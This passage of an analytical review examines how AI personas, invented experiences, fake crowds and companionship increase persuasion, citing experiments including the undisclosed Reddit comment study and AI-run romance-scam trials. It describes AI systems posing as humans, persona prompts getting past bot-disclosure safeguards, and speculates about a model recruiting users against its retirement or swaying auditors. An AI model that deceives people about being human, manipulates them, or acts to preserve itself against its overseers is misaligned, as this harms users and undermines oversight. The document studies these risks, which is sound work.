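The best evidence on perceived sincerity comes from experiments on empathy. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a difficult situation. Each person got a reply from a human or an AI, labelled correctly or incorrectly. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies, but people felt less heard when they thought a reply came from an AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that accurately labelled replies from the two sources did equally well. The AI label therefore roughly cancelled out the advantage of the AI's better wording.

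*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people in which an AI wrote all the replies. People found the replies more empathic and supportive when the researchers said a human had written them. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) describes a class project that repeated one of these studies with a newer model and 272 participants, and also found an advantage for the human label.

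The table shows, in standard deviations, how much higher ratings were under a human label than under an AI label. It includes *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024), which compared ratings of identical medical advice, and *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026), which studied relationship advice.

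| Experiment | What people rated | Advantage of the human label |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin and colleagues, study 1a | Empathy | 0.34 |
| Rubin and colleagues, study 1a | Mutual warmth, energy and trust | 0.43 |
| Zhao | Empathy | 0.47 |
| Zhao | Mutual warmth, energy and trust | 0.37 |
| Reis and colleagues, study 1 | Empathy | 0.27 |
| Reis and colleagues, study 1 | Reliability | 0.28 |
| Festor and colleagues, experiment 2 | Overall quality | 0.26 |
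| Festor and colleagues, experiment 2 | Emotional empathy | 0.21 |

These are small to moderate effects. Zhao's estimate is the largest but also very uncertain, with an interval from about 0.2 to 0.7.

The label's effect also depends on the kind of empathy. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* explains that Rubin and colleagues had the AI write some replies that mainly showed understanding and others that expressed shared feelings or concern. The label made almost no difference to the first kind, but it did affect the second. This fits the idea of sincerity, because a woman can judge from the words alone whether a reply shows an understanding of her problem with her sister, but whether anyone shares her sadness depends on the speaker. As Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) note, people tend to think AI can't truly feel or care.

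Festor and colleagues are more sceptical that the label matters. They asked people to rate advice that other people and GPT-4 had written for a friend facing a possible break-up. In their first experiment, with 641 people in the final sample, the label had no significant effect on any of the four ratings. In the second, with 500 people and more prominent labels, it affected two. They conclude that readers respond mainly to the language. This fairly describes the relative sizes of the effects, since the AI's texts were rated about half a standard deviation higher on quality than the human ones in both experiments.

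But the first experiment is weak evidence that the label makes no difference. The researchers used a strict threshold for significance (p < .01), and the average rating was lowest under the AI label in all eight comparisons. They also excluded 288 people who couldn't recall what they had been told about authorship. Their participants were judging advice written for somebody else, whereas Rubin's had just confided an experience of their own, and readers with nothing at stake may not care much whether the writer means it.

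People's choices also suggest that sincerity matters to them. Many of Rubin's participants preferred waiting for a human reply to getting an immediate one from an AI, and some chose to wait just to have a human read what they had written, without replying. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), people chose repeatedly between accurately labelled human and AI replies. They usually chose the human, but rated the AI's replies higher than the human's when they chose the AI. The ratings may be slightly biased in the AI's favour, because people presumably chose it more often when they were well disposed towards it.

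This evidence is about comfort, which may not translate into influence. An AI that people avoid when they are upset has fewer chances to advise them, but none of these experiments gave people advice and measured whether they took it. A direct test could recommend seeing a doctor about a cough, with or without the sentence "I've been worrying about you since yesterday", tell people that either a human or an AI wrote the message, and count how many made an appointment. If the added sentence increased appointments only when people thought a human wrote it, an AI would need to claim to be human to gain influence by sounding sincere.

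### "It happened to me"

In *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts* (2021), Emily Kubin, Curtis Puryear, Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray found that personal experiences earned more respect from opponents than facts did. Their 15 studies covered subjects including guns, abortion and immigration. Most people they asked had thought that facts would earn an opponent's respect. A man who opposes gun control because an intruder once attacked his family seemed more rational to opponents than one who cited statistics. Experiences involving harm worked best. In moral disagreements, people also doubted experiences less than facts.

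The result concerns respect, and someone can respect an opponent without agreeing with him, so it doesn't contradict the finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that factual claims are particularly good at changing policy opinions. Respect may matter most at the start of a conversation, when a person is deciding whether to listen.

An AI has no lived experiences, so it must do without them, borrow somebody else's or invent its own. A dishonest operator is tempted to have it invent them because readers can't check a stranger's account of a burglary the way they can check a crime statistic.

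Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used language models to write more than a thousand comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. They did not tell users that the comments were AI-generated. Some accounts claimed to be a male rape victim, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers measured persuasion by the "deltas" that users can award to comments that change their view, even slightly.

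The researchers randomly assigned posts to three kinds of AI comment. Generic comments were based only on the post. Personalised comments also used the author's age, gender, politics and other traits, which another model had guessed from the author's posting history. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. According to the researchers' draft, about 17 percent of the generic comments, 18 percent of the personalised ones and 9 percent of the third kind earned a delta, three to six times the rate for human commenters. After the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, users were furious, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

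The experiment shows that people on a live forum can find AI comments persuasive when they think other users wrote them, but not that the invented biographies made the comments persuasive. The researchers varied how much the model knew about the reader, but did not randomly assign which comments claimed an identity or an experience. They also didn't show anyone the same comments labelled as AI. A generic comment might have earned its delta because it made a good argument, because it included an invented memory, or because the reader thought a fellow user had taken the trouble to reply.

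Comparing the comments that claimed an experience with those that didn't wouldn't solve the problem. A model is more likely to pose as a rape victim in a discussion of sexual violence than in one about tax, and people may be more or less willing to change their minds about sexual violence than about tax. The human commenters are also an imperfect comparison, because they chose which posts to answer and many may have put in less effort.

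Jung and colleagues come closer to isolating claimed experience in *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026). They analysed 170 Americans' conversations with a chatbot about worries over work. One group talked with GPT-4o without a persona, and a second with a version that made brief, general remarks about its own feelings or preferences. For a third group, the system invented five people who had been through something similar, and each user picked one to talk to. One of these characters told a user that it had won a promotion by making itself more visible to senior managers.

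| Rating out of seven | No persona | General remarks about itself | Invented shared experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is relevant to me | 4.19 | 4.24 | 5.75 |
| I feel a bond with the agent | 2.89 | 3.25 | 4.26 |

General self-disclosure had very little effect, but a relevant invented past made a clear difference, even though the questionnaire called the agent "virtual". The bond was still modest, just above the scale's midpoint. Only the third group chose their partner, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that this choice may have raised the ratings by itself. A better comparison would let everyone choose, with some people choosing between advisers who differed only in their areas of expertise.

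Users' messages to the invented fellow sufferer also contained less self-disclosure on average (0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3) than messages to the version with no persona (0.90) or the version that made general remarks (1.11). Users confided in return 62 percent of the time when the character confided something personal, compared with 25 percent after its other messages. They seem to have matched the character's confidences without confiding more overall.

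Oh and colleagues measured rapport, but didn't test whether anyone followed the character's advice about promotion. If people did follow it, the reason might be the story itself rather than the character telling it. An AI could honestly report that a nurse in a published interview had left her job at fifty and never regretted it. Researchers could compare this version with one in which the AI claims to be the nurse and another in which a human makes the same claim. If all three worked equally well, a good story about lived experience would be enough to influence people without a persona.

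### Stating a consensus and staging one

There are two ways to use apparent consensus. An AI can state that many people agree, for example by citing a poll in which 70 percent of residents support a new bus line. Or an operator can simulate agreement by having 70 accounts praise the bus line as if they were residents.

A claim of consensus can influence people through text alone. In a 2008 study by Noah Goldstein, Robert Cialdini and Vladas Griskevicius, a card in hotel bathrooms told guests that most other guests reused their towels. About 44 percent of those guests reused theirs, compared with 35 percent of guests whose card appealed to the environment. A later attempt to repeat the result in Germany failed, so the effect may depend on local habits. Readers of such a claim can ask where the number came from.

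Someone who sees 70 residents praising the bus line works out for herself how many people support it, and will probably think they reached their opinions separately. Agreement among many people is stronger evidence when they did. Suppose she thinks a landlord is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, and tenants are 1.5 times as likely to recommend an honest landlord as a dishonest one. One recommendation raises the probability that he is honest from 50 to 60 percent. Five independent recommendations multiply the odds by 1.5 five times, or about 7.6, which raises the probability to 88 percent. If the landlord's chatbot wrote all five, they are no evidence of his honesty, but she will still put the probability at 88 percent if she thinks five tenants wrote them independently.

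Faking a crowd therefore depends on presenting its members as human, although each may need hardly any personality. In a 2013 experiment, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly chosen comments on a news site a single fake "up" vote as soon as they appeared. This raised the comments' final ratings by 25 percent on average. A vote has no style, name or history, and influences people only because they take it for somebody's opinion.

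People faked mass public support before language models existed. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments sent to the US Federal Communications Commission about its 2017 net neutrality rules were fake, and that one college student had submitted 7.7 million of them. Many of the fakes were easy to spot because they repeated the same wording. A language model can give each fake commenter different wording, a different job and a different reason, so fluent text makes the deception harder to detect.

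In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), Song, Tan and colleagues had people discuss social issues with either one AI agent or several. The content was the same, but people who heard it from several agents felt more social pressure and moved further towards the agents' opinion. This suggests that a consensus among machines can have some influence without any claim to be human, as the computers-as-social-actors thesis would predict.

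People may also be swayed by several agents because they think each one has checked the question separately, when all of them may run on the same model and share its errors. Song's experiment can't distinguish this mistake from a wish to fit in. Telling half the participants that one model wrote every agent's lines would help, because it should remove the apparent independence but leave the pressure of being outnumbered.

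An earlier experiment with robots suggests that the pressure has limits. In 2018 Anna-Lisa Vollmer and her colleagues had people judge the lengths of lines after three small humanoid robots had all given the same wrong answer. Children aged seven to nine often went along with the robots. Adults didn't, although they conformed to a group of humans. The correct answers were obvious, so adults didn't need the robots' opinion, and they apparently didn't mind disagreeing with them. On a contested social issue, the agents' agreement might seem more informative.

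Schroeder, Cha and colleagues consider a much larger version of the problem in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026. They describe swarms of AI agents that keep persistent identities, coordinate towards a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt to how people respond. The agents could join a gardening group, talk about gardening for months, and then begin to agree with each other about an election. The researchers warn that such swarms could create a "synthetic consensus" that people mistake for public opinion.

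The paper is a warning and a set of policy proposals, and doesn't measure how many opinions a swarm would change. The technology can plausibly do what the researchers describe, but people may trust online crowds less once they know how easily someone can fake them. That would limit the operator's influence, but it would also make everyone else harder to believe, including real residents who praised a bus line.

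### Moved by a novel or a laughter track

One objection is that people don't need a sincere speaker to be moved. Readers cry over Anna Karenina knowing she never existed, and an actor who praises a mattress can sell it to people who know the company paid him. If so, an AI's story might be just as persuasive when everyone knows nobody lived it.

Good evidence supports part of this objection. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) had people read a story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Readers who were more absorbed in the story held beliefs that fitted it better, for example about how much freedom psychiatric patients should have. Whether the researchers presented it as fact or fiction made no detectable difference. An AI can write absorbing stories, though perhaps not yet as well as people do. In research that Festor and colleagues cite, readers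 found human-written stories more empathic than AI-written ones, regardless of who they thought had written them.

Oh's participants may have responded this way too, since they had picked their adviser from a menu of five and could easily have treated it as a character. People can evidently feel some bond with a character even when they have reason to think its past is invented, so claimed experience doesn't always need to deceive anyone to have an effect.

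But a story can affect a reader without giving her anything to rely on. James Frey's *A Million Little Pieces* sold millions of copies as a memoir of addiction and recovery. In 2006, after an investigation showed that he had invented important parts of it, the publisher offered refunds. The prose was as vivid as before, but a reader who had taken the book as evidence that an addict could recover through willpower could no longer rely on it. Similarly, a man who stopped his medication because a chatbot said it had done so and felt better would be relying on an experience that never happened.

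Advertising fits this distinction. An actor in a mattress advertisement can make the product familiar and appealing without being sincere, but advertisers still pay for testimonials from people who appear to be real customers. This suggests that buyers give some weight to whether the speaker has slept on the mattress.

Who people think is laughing can affect their response even to a laughter track, which audiences know is canned and may laugh along with anyway. In 2005 Michael Platow and his colleagues played Australian students a recording of a comedian with canned laughter. The students laughed more when they thought the laughter came from students at their own university than when they thought it came from supporters of a political party they didn't identify with, although the sound was identical.

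## Where a persona would most increase the influence of a misused or misaligned AI

Some kinds of influence are useful only if they last. A party that wins over a voter in March needs him to stay persuaded until the election in November, and a swindler may need a victim to keep trusting him for weeks despite doubts. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure opinions a few minutes after one conversation, so they could miss much of the influence a persona would add for someone misusing an AI or for a misaligned AI.

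Over a longer period, an AI's influence depends on how many people engage with it, how often, how much each contact sways them, and how much of that effect lasts. These factors multiply, so a very persuasive chatbot that nobody uses has no influence. Different parts of a persona could affect these factors differently.

| Part of the persona | People who engage | How often | Effect per contact | How long it lasts |
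|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike style | May attract some and put off others | Perhaps a little more | Mixed, often too small to detect | Unknown |
| Claimed humanity | More, where people would ignore a machine | Unknown | Sometimes larger | May vanish if people learn the truth |
| Standing relationship | Only those who want one | More | Untested | Longer, if later contacts renew it |

Experiments comparing a persona with plain text have mostly measured the effect per contact, which may not be what matters most. Chen and colleagues, who distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it, concluded in 2025 that chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial persuasion threat to democracies, largely because it is hard to get enough people to talk to them. Conversations in the contest with expert debaters lasted a median of 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that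 it is hard to get this much attention from people who aren't being paid to take a survey.

A relationship might solve this problem. The widower talks to Rosa every evening and would never open a bank's chatbot, so Rosa doesn't have to argue better than the chatbot to have more influence on him. If so, a persona increases influence mainly by getting people to come back, and an experiment that pays every participant to have the same single conversation will miss this effect.

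Usefulness also brings people back, and is presumably why many of the hundreds of millions of people who talk to general-purpose chatbots each week return. So a persona adds influence through repeated attention only if it brings back people who would not have returned for the help alone.

### What repeated contact could add

In the contest with expert debaters, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over about ten months. If it shrank by the same fraction each month, it would have lost about 17 percent a month, with a half-life of about 3.6 months. The follow-up estimate has an interval from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the half-life could be between about two and five months.

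The effects of repeated conversations can't simply add up. If people had the same conversation every month and each one added 12.9 points to whatever remained of the earlier effect, the total would be 23.6 points after the second conversation and 50.6 after the sixth. That would move someone who started in the middle of the 100-point scale past the end of it. The total would eventually level off at 74 points, or at almost 300 if the conversations were weekly.

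At the other extreme, the effects of repeated conversations might not compound, and each conversation would only restore the effect to 12.9 points. A monthly conversation would then keep the effect between about 10.7 and 12.9 points, compared with 1.9 points ten months after a single conversation. An operator who talked monthly with a loyal audience could have as much lasting effect as one who talked once with each member of an audience almost seven times as large. This assumes that later conversations work as well as the first.

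The assumption of a constant half-life is also doubtful. In their earlier experiments on political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues found that only 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, not 83 percent. If 40 percent remained each month, the combined effect of monthly conversations would level off at a believable 21.5 points. But a single conversation would then have almost no effect after ten months, when the later study still found 1.9 points. The two studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the effect disappears quickly and a small part lasts much longer.

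An effect can also shrink because the control group changes its opinion, even if nobody who was persuaded changes back. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) analyses an experiment by Corbett and Tangen in which an AI corrected a misconception and a control group had a neutral conversation with an AI. The gap between the groups narrowed by 15.8 points over two months. Only 6.0 of those points came from belief in the misconception rebounding among people who had received the correction. The other 9.8 came from belief falling in the control group, which had received no correction. The exact split depends on assumptions about people who dropped out. The fall from 12.9 points to 1.9 is also measured against a control group, so some of it may have the same cause.

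*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) is one of the few studies to repeat the conversations. Help from an AI improved people's accuracy in judging possible misinformation by 22.4 percentage points in the first session, 15.3 points two weeks later and 26.1 points after four weeks, so it didn't clearly lose its effect with repetition. But people's accuracy on new items they judged alone was 15.3 points lower in week four than at the start. They may have come to depend on the AI, although boredom with the task could produce a similar decline.

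These results don't settle whether several conversations move the same opinion further than one. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning people to one, three or six conversations about the same policy and measuring everyone's opinion on the same date months later. If half of each group talked to a plain chatbot and half to one with a persona, the experiment would also show whether a persona makes the change in opinion fade more slowly.

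### Whether a persona brings people back

The most direct evidence on returning to a chatbot comes from Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days chatting with Replika or playing *New York Times* word games such as Wordle. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people.

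Four weeks after the study ended, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Fourteen of those assigned to Replika had kept using it after the study, compared with 40 of those assigned to the word games. Six were still using Replika at the time of the survey, and 26 were still playing the games.

This counts against the idea that a persona will bring back almost anyone who tries it. The *New York Times* games are a demanding comparison, though, because there is a new puzzle every day and the games are famously habit-forming. A comparison with a plain chatbot would have better shown what the persona added. The participants also hadn't sought out a companion, unlike most people who install Replika.

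An operator might not need to keep most people. Six out of 65 is about nine percent, which would still be a large audience among several million people. People who began the study wanting company or someone to talk to saw Replika as more humanlike, and people who saw it as more humanlike reported that it affected their social lives more. Surprisingly, lonelier people did not tend to see it as more humanlike. A relationship with an AI may therefore strongly influence a minority without this showing in the average, and that minority need not be the loneliest people.

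In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 110 people who already had AI companions to talk once a week for four weeks to a chatbot with no particular character. At first people saw the new chatbot differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. People who saw their own companion as more humanlike or more capable tended to see the new chatbot that way too.

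If these users carry over their way of relating to one chatbot to the next, an operator could benefit without designing much of a persona. But some people rate everything highly, which would also make their opinions of two chatbots similar. A comparison group without AI companions would show whether having one makes people warm to a new chatbot faster.

Neither study measured whether people took the AI's advice, but Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked about this in *Tailored to you*. For five days, 992 people talked with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day about their relationships, on topics such as setting boundaries or repairing a friendship. One version of the AI had access to the earlier conversations, one had a profile of the user from a long questionnaire, and one had no information about the user.

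People felt closer to the AI after each session and reported being more receptive to its advice. Closeness grew about as fast with the version that had no information about them. After the first session, people were less receptive to the personalised versions, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations, although the version with the questionnaire later caught up. The researchers suggest that an adviser that seems to know too much too soon may feel intrusive. Memory can't explain the early gap, because the version with memory had nothing stored on the first day. But its instructions to personalise replies may have been enough to make people less receptive.

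The trial supports part of the hypothesis about repeated attention, because closeness and receptiveness to advice both rose with contact. It gives less support to the claim that a persona is responsible, because there was a rise even when the AI greeted its user as a stranger every day. But the researchers paid everyone to return and had no comparison group that went five days without talking to an AI, so some of the rise may have come from the changing topics or from participants growing used to the questions.

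People became less comfortable asking others for advice, whether they used the version that remembered them or the one that knew nothing about them. This could matter as much as closeness. If the widower stops discussing money with his daughter, he will no longer hear his daughter's opinion alongside Rosa's suggestion about the savings account. However, the study measured how people felt after five days and didn't track whom they later asked.

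### Scams that begin with friendship

Romance-baiting scammers are the clearest example of operators who need a persona. They befriend or court strangers by text for weeks, then persuade them to put money into fake cryptocurrency platforms. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders, many of them trafficking victims whom criminal groups had forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia.

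One operation in Myanmar had about 300 staff, and 87 percent of them worked on finding targets and gaining their trust. Senior staff took over only when it was time to ask for money. Workers dropped targets who replied rarely or remained suspicious. The groups evidently think repeated attention is worth a lot of labour, although the labour is cheap because they coerce so much of it.

The researchers then tested whether an AI could gain people's trust. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners they believed were human. One was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI system built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which posed as a software engineer from Mumbai or a social media consultant from Delhi. It made typing errors, waited before replying, kept to a daily schedule and started new conversations after long silences.

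On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46 percent of volunteers and the humans with 18 percent. Volunteers also reported more emotional trust in the AI, which one called "almost addictive", and sent it about 70 to 80 percent of their messages.

The difference between the percentages amounts to only about six people. The AI recommended a productivity app and the humans recommended a puzzle app, so some volunteers may have preferred the productivity app. The human partners were also ordinary staff doing this for work, whereas real scammers have months of practice and may face violence if they fail. Most importantly, installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over one's savings.

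The experiment doesn't show how much the AI gained by claiming to be human, because both partners made that claim. Volunteers praised the AI for listening well and taking an interest in them, and an openly artificial companion could do the same. Such a companion might have persuaded just as many people to install an app. It seems less likely to persuade someone to invest for a future together, since the victim of a romance scam believes there is a person to share it with.

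In an investment scam built on a false friendship, a persona probably helps at every stage. A false identity gets replies from people who would ignore a machine, affection keeps them writing every day, and the supposed friend's success as an investor makes the eventual request for money more convincing. The persona can lose its influence immediately if the victim discovers the deception, but by then the scammer may already have the money. The same discovery would do much more harm to a political campaign that wanted to change opinions lastingly.

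Fully automated romance scams may still have been rare in 2025. All 34 insiders researchers interviewed about AI said workers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. But the researchers heard no reports of an AI running the whole scam, and insiders said trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to the models.

### The campaigns to save GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o as an option in ChatGPT. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. In January 2026 the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Users campaigned again under the hashtag #keep4o, but OpenAI retired the model on 13 February.

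These campaigns suggest that attachment to an AI can lead people to act even if the AI doesn't argue for anything. Users wrote to the company, signed petitions and threatened to cancel their subscriptions because they didn't want to lose the model. Some were attached to it as a companion, but others preferred its prose or had built their work around it, and customers often object when a company withdraws something they pay for. Nobody randomly assigned people to a warm or a plain version of GPT-4o, so we can't tell how many would have campaigned for an equally useful but less warm model.

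The campaigns also don't show that GPT-4o wanted to survive or had tried to recruit defenders. Customers can campaign for a product that did nothing to encourage them, as Coca-Cola's did in 1985, when they protested until the company brought back its old recipe. But a chatbot can ask users for help, so the possibility deserves a test. Researchers could tell a model that its developer would soon retire either it or an unrelated model, and then compare how often it encouraged users to object. If it consistently did so more often when it was the one being retired, that would be some evidence that it favoured its own survival, although it might only be imitating stories about machines that fear being switched off.

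Attachment could still make a misaligned model more dangerous without any such intention. A developer that found a serious fault in a popular model would have to withdraw something that some of its customers loved. Developers also train models partly on what users like, which may favour models that users will later defend. The outcome in 2026 suggests that this influence has limits, since the first protest kept GPT-4o available for about six more months and the second failed. A company might find such a protest harder to resist if ten percent of its customers were attached to the model.

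A misaligned AI might gain more by influencing a few important people than by befriending millions. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the people who audit AI systems as possible targets. An auditor already has to spend hours with the model, so it doesn't need a persona to get her attention. Whether she accepts its explanation of a suspicious result probably depends more on its past accuracy than on its warmth. A friendly manner might make her a little more reluctant to report the result, but the companion trials give little indication of how much, because their participants had no such responsibility.

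### What disclosure and plainer design would change

Lawmakers have mostly responded to humanlike AI by requiring disclosure. The European Union requires chatbot providers to tell people they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Since February 2025, its AI Act has also banned purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban would probably not cover an AI companion that persuaded someone to open a slightly worse savings account.

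A California law in force since 2019 prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Another, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break.

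China's rules on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. Beyond disclosure, the draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 required a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use, barred companion services from obstructing users who wanted to leave, and prohibited providers from making emotional dependence a design goal. These provisions address how often and how long people use an AI, which labeling it as AI may barely affect.

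The next table gives a rough judgement of what disclosure and plainer design would do if operators complied. "Plainer design" means the AI expresses no feelings, claims no experiences and doesn't present itself as a friend.

| Channel | If people know it is an AI | If its design is plainer |
|---|---|---|
| Informational argument | Open | Open |
| Authority from expertise | Open | Open |
| Authority from impersonating an official | Closed | Open if the AI still poses as the official |
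| Liking and closeness | Mostly open | Narrower |
| Reciprocity | Narrower, unless a human benefits | Perhaps slightly narrower |
| Consistency | Mostly open | Mostly open |
| Sincerity and lived experience | Narrower | Narrower |
| Apparent consensus from a fake crowd | Mostly closed | Open if the accounts still pass as human |

Disclosure helps most against influence that depends on a false identity, such as a fake official, an invented romantic partner or 70 imaginary residents. But the people behind these deceptions are the least likely to obey disclosure laws. Developers could help by preventing their models from denying that they are AI, but Gressel and colleagues found that a persona prompt easily overcame this safeguard. They asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 five questions such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each, and none of the answers disclosed that they came from an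 AI. Newer models may do better, but criminals can also remove the safeguards from openly available models.

Filters that look for harmful messages are not an easy substitute. The same researchers tested three commercial filters on 250 artificial romance-baiting conversations. The filters flagged only a few, and none of those contained anything that should have triggered them. One filter flagged an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment. Almost all the early messages in these scams are friendly, so a filter would have to recognise the pattern over weeks, including the eventual turn towards money.

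Disclosure is weak for a different reason with lawful companions, whose users already know they are talking to an AI. A plainer design would do more than disclosure to weaken the widower's attachment to Rosa, but it would not weaken a chatbot's arguments. It might even make them more persuasive, as the plain assistant's success in the flood experiment suggests. It could also take away company the widower values, and it is uncertain how much it would reduce the AI's influence. If people relate to a new chatbot the way they related to an earlier companion, as Hwang's study hints, making one product plainer may affect its existing users less than new ones.

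Revealing an AI's purpose may reduce its influence more than revealing that it is an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot became much less persuasive when people learned its aim and instructions. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) studied a similar disclosure after longer contact. For a month, 22 adults chatted with a companion called Day without knowing that it had a goal for each conversation, such as getting them to talk about their feelings. When the researchers revealed these strategies, some participants felt empowered, while others were disenchanted and felt that someone had been secretly directing the conversations.

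That study was small, and Day wasn't trying to sell anything or change anyone's politics, but the results suggest that people still care about a hidden agenda after a month of friendly conversation. The widower already knows that Rosa is an AI, so a notice saying so would add nothing, but he might reconsider the savings account if he learned that the bank had paid for her to mention it.
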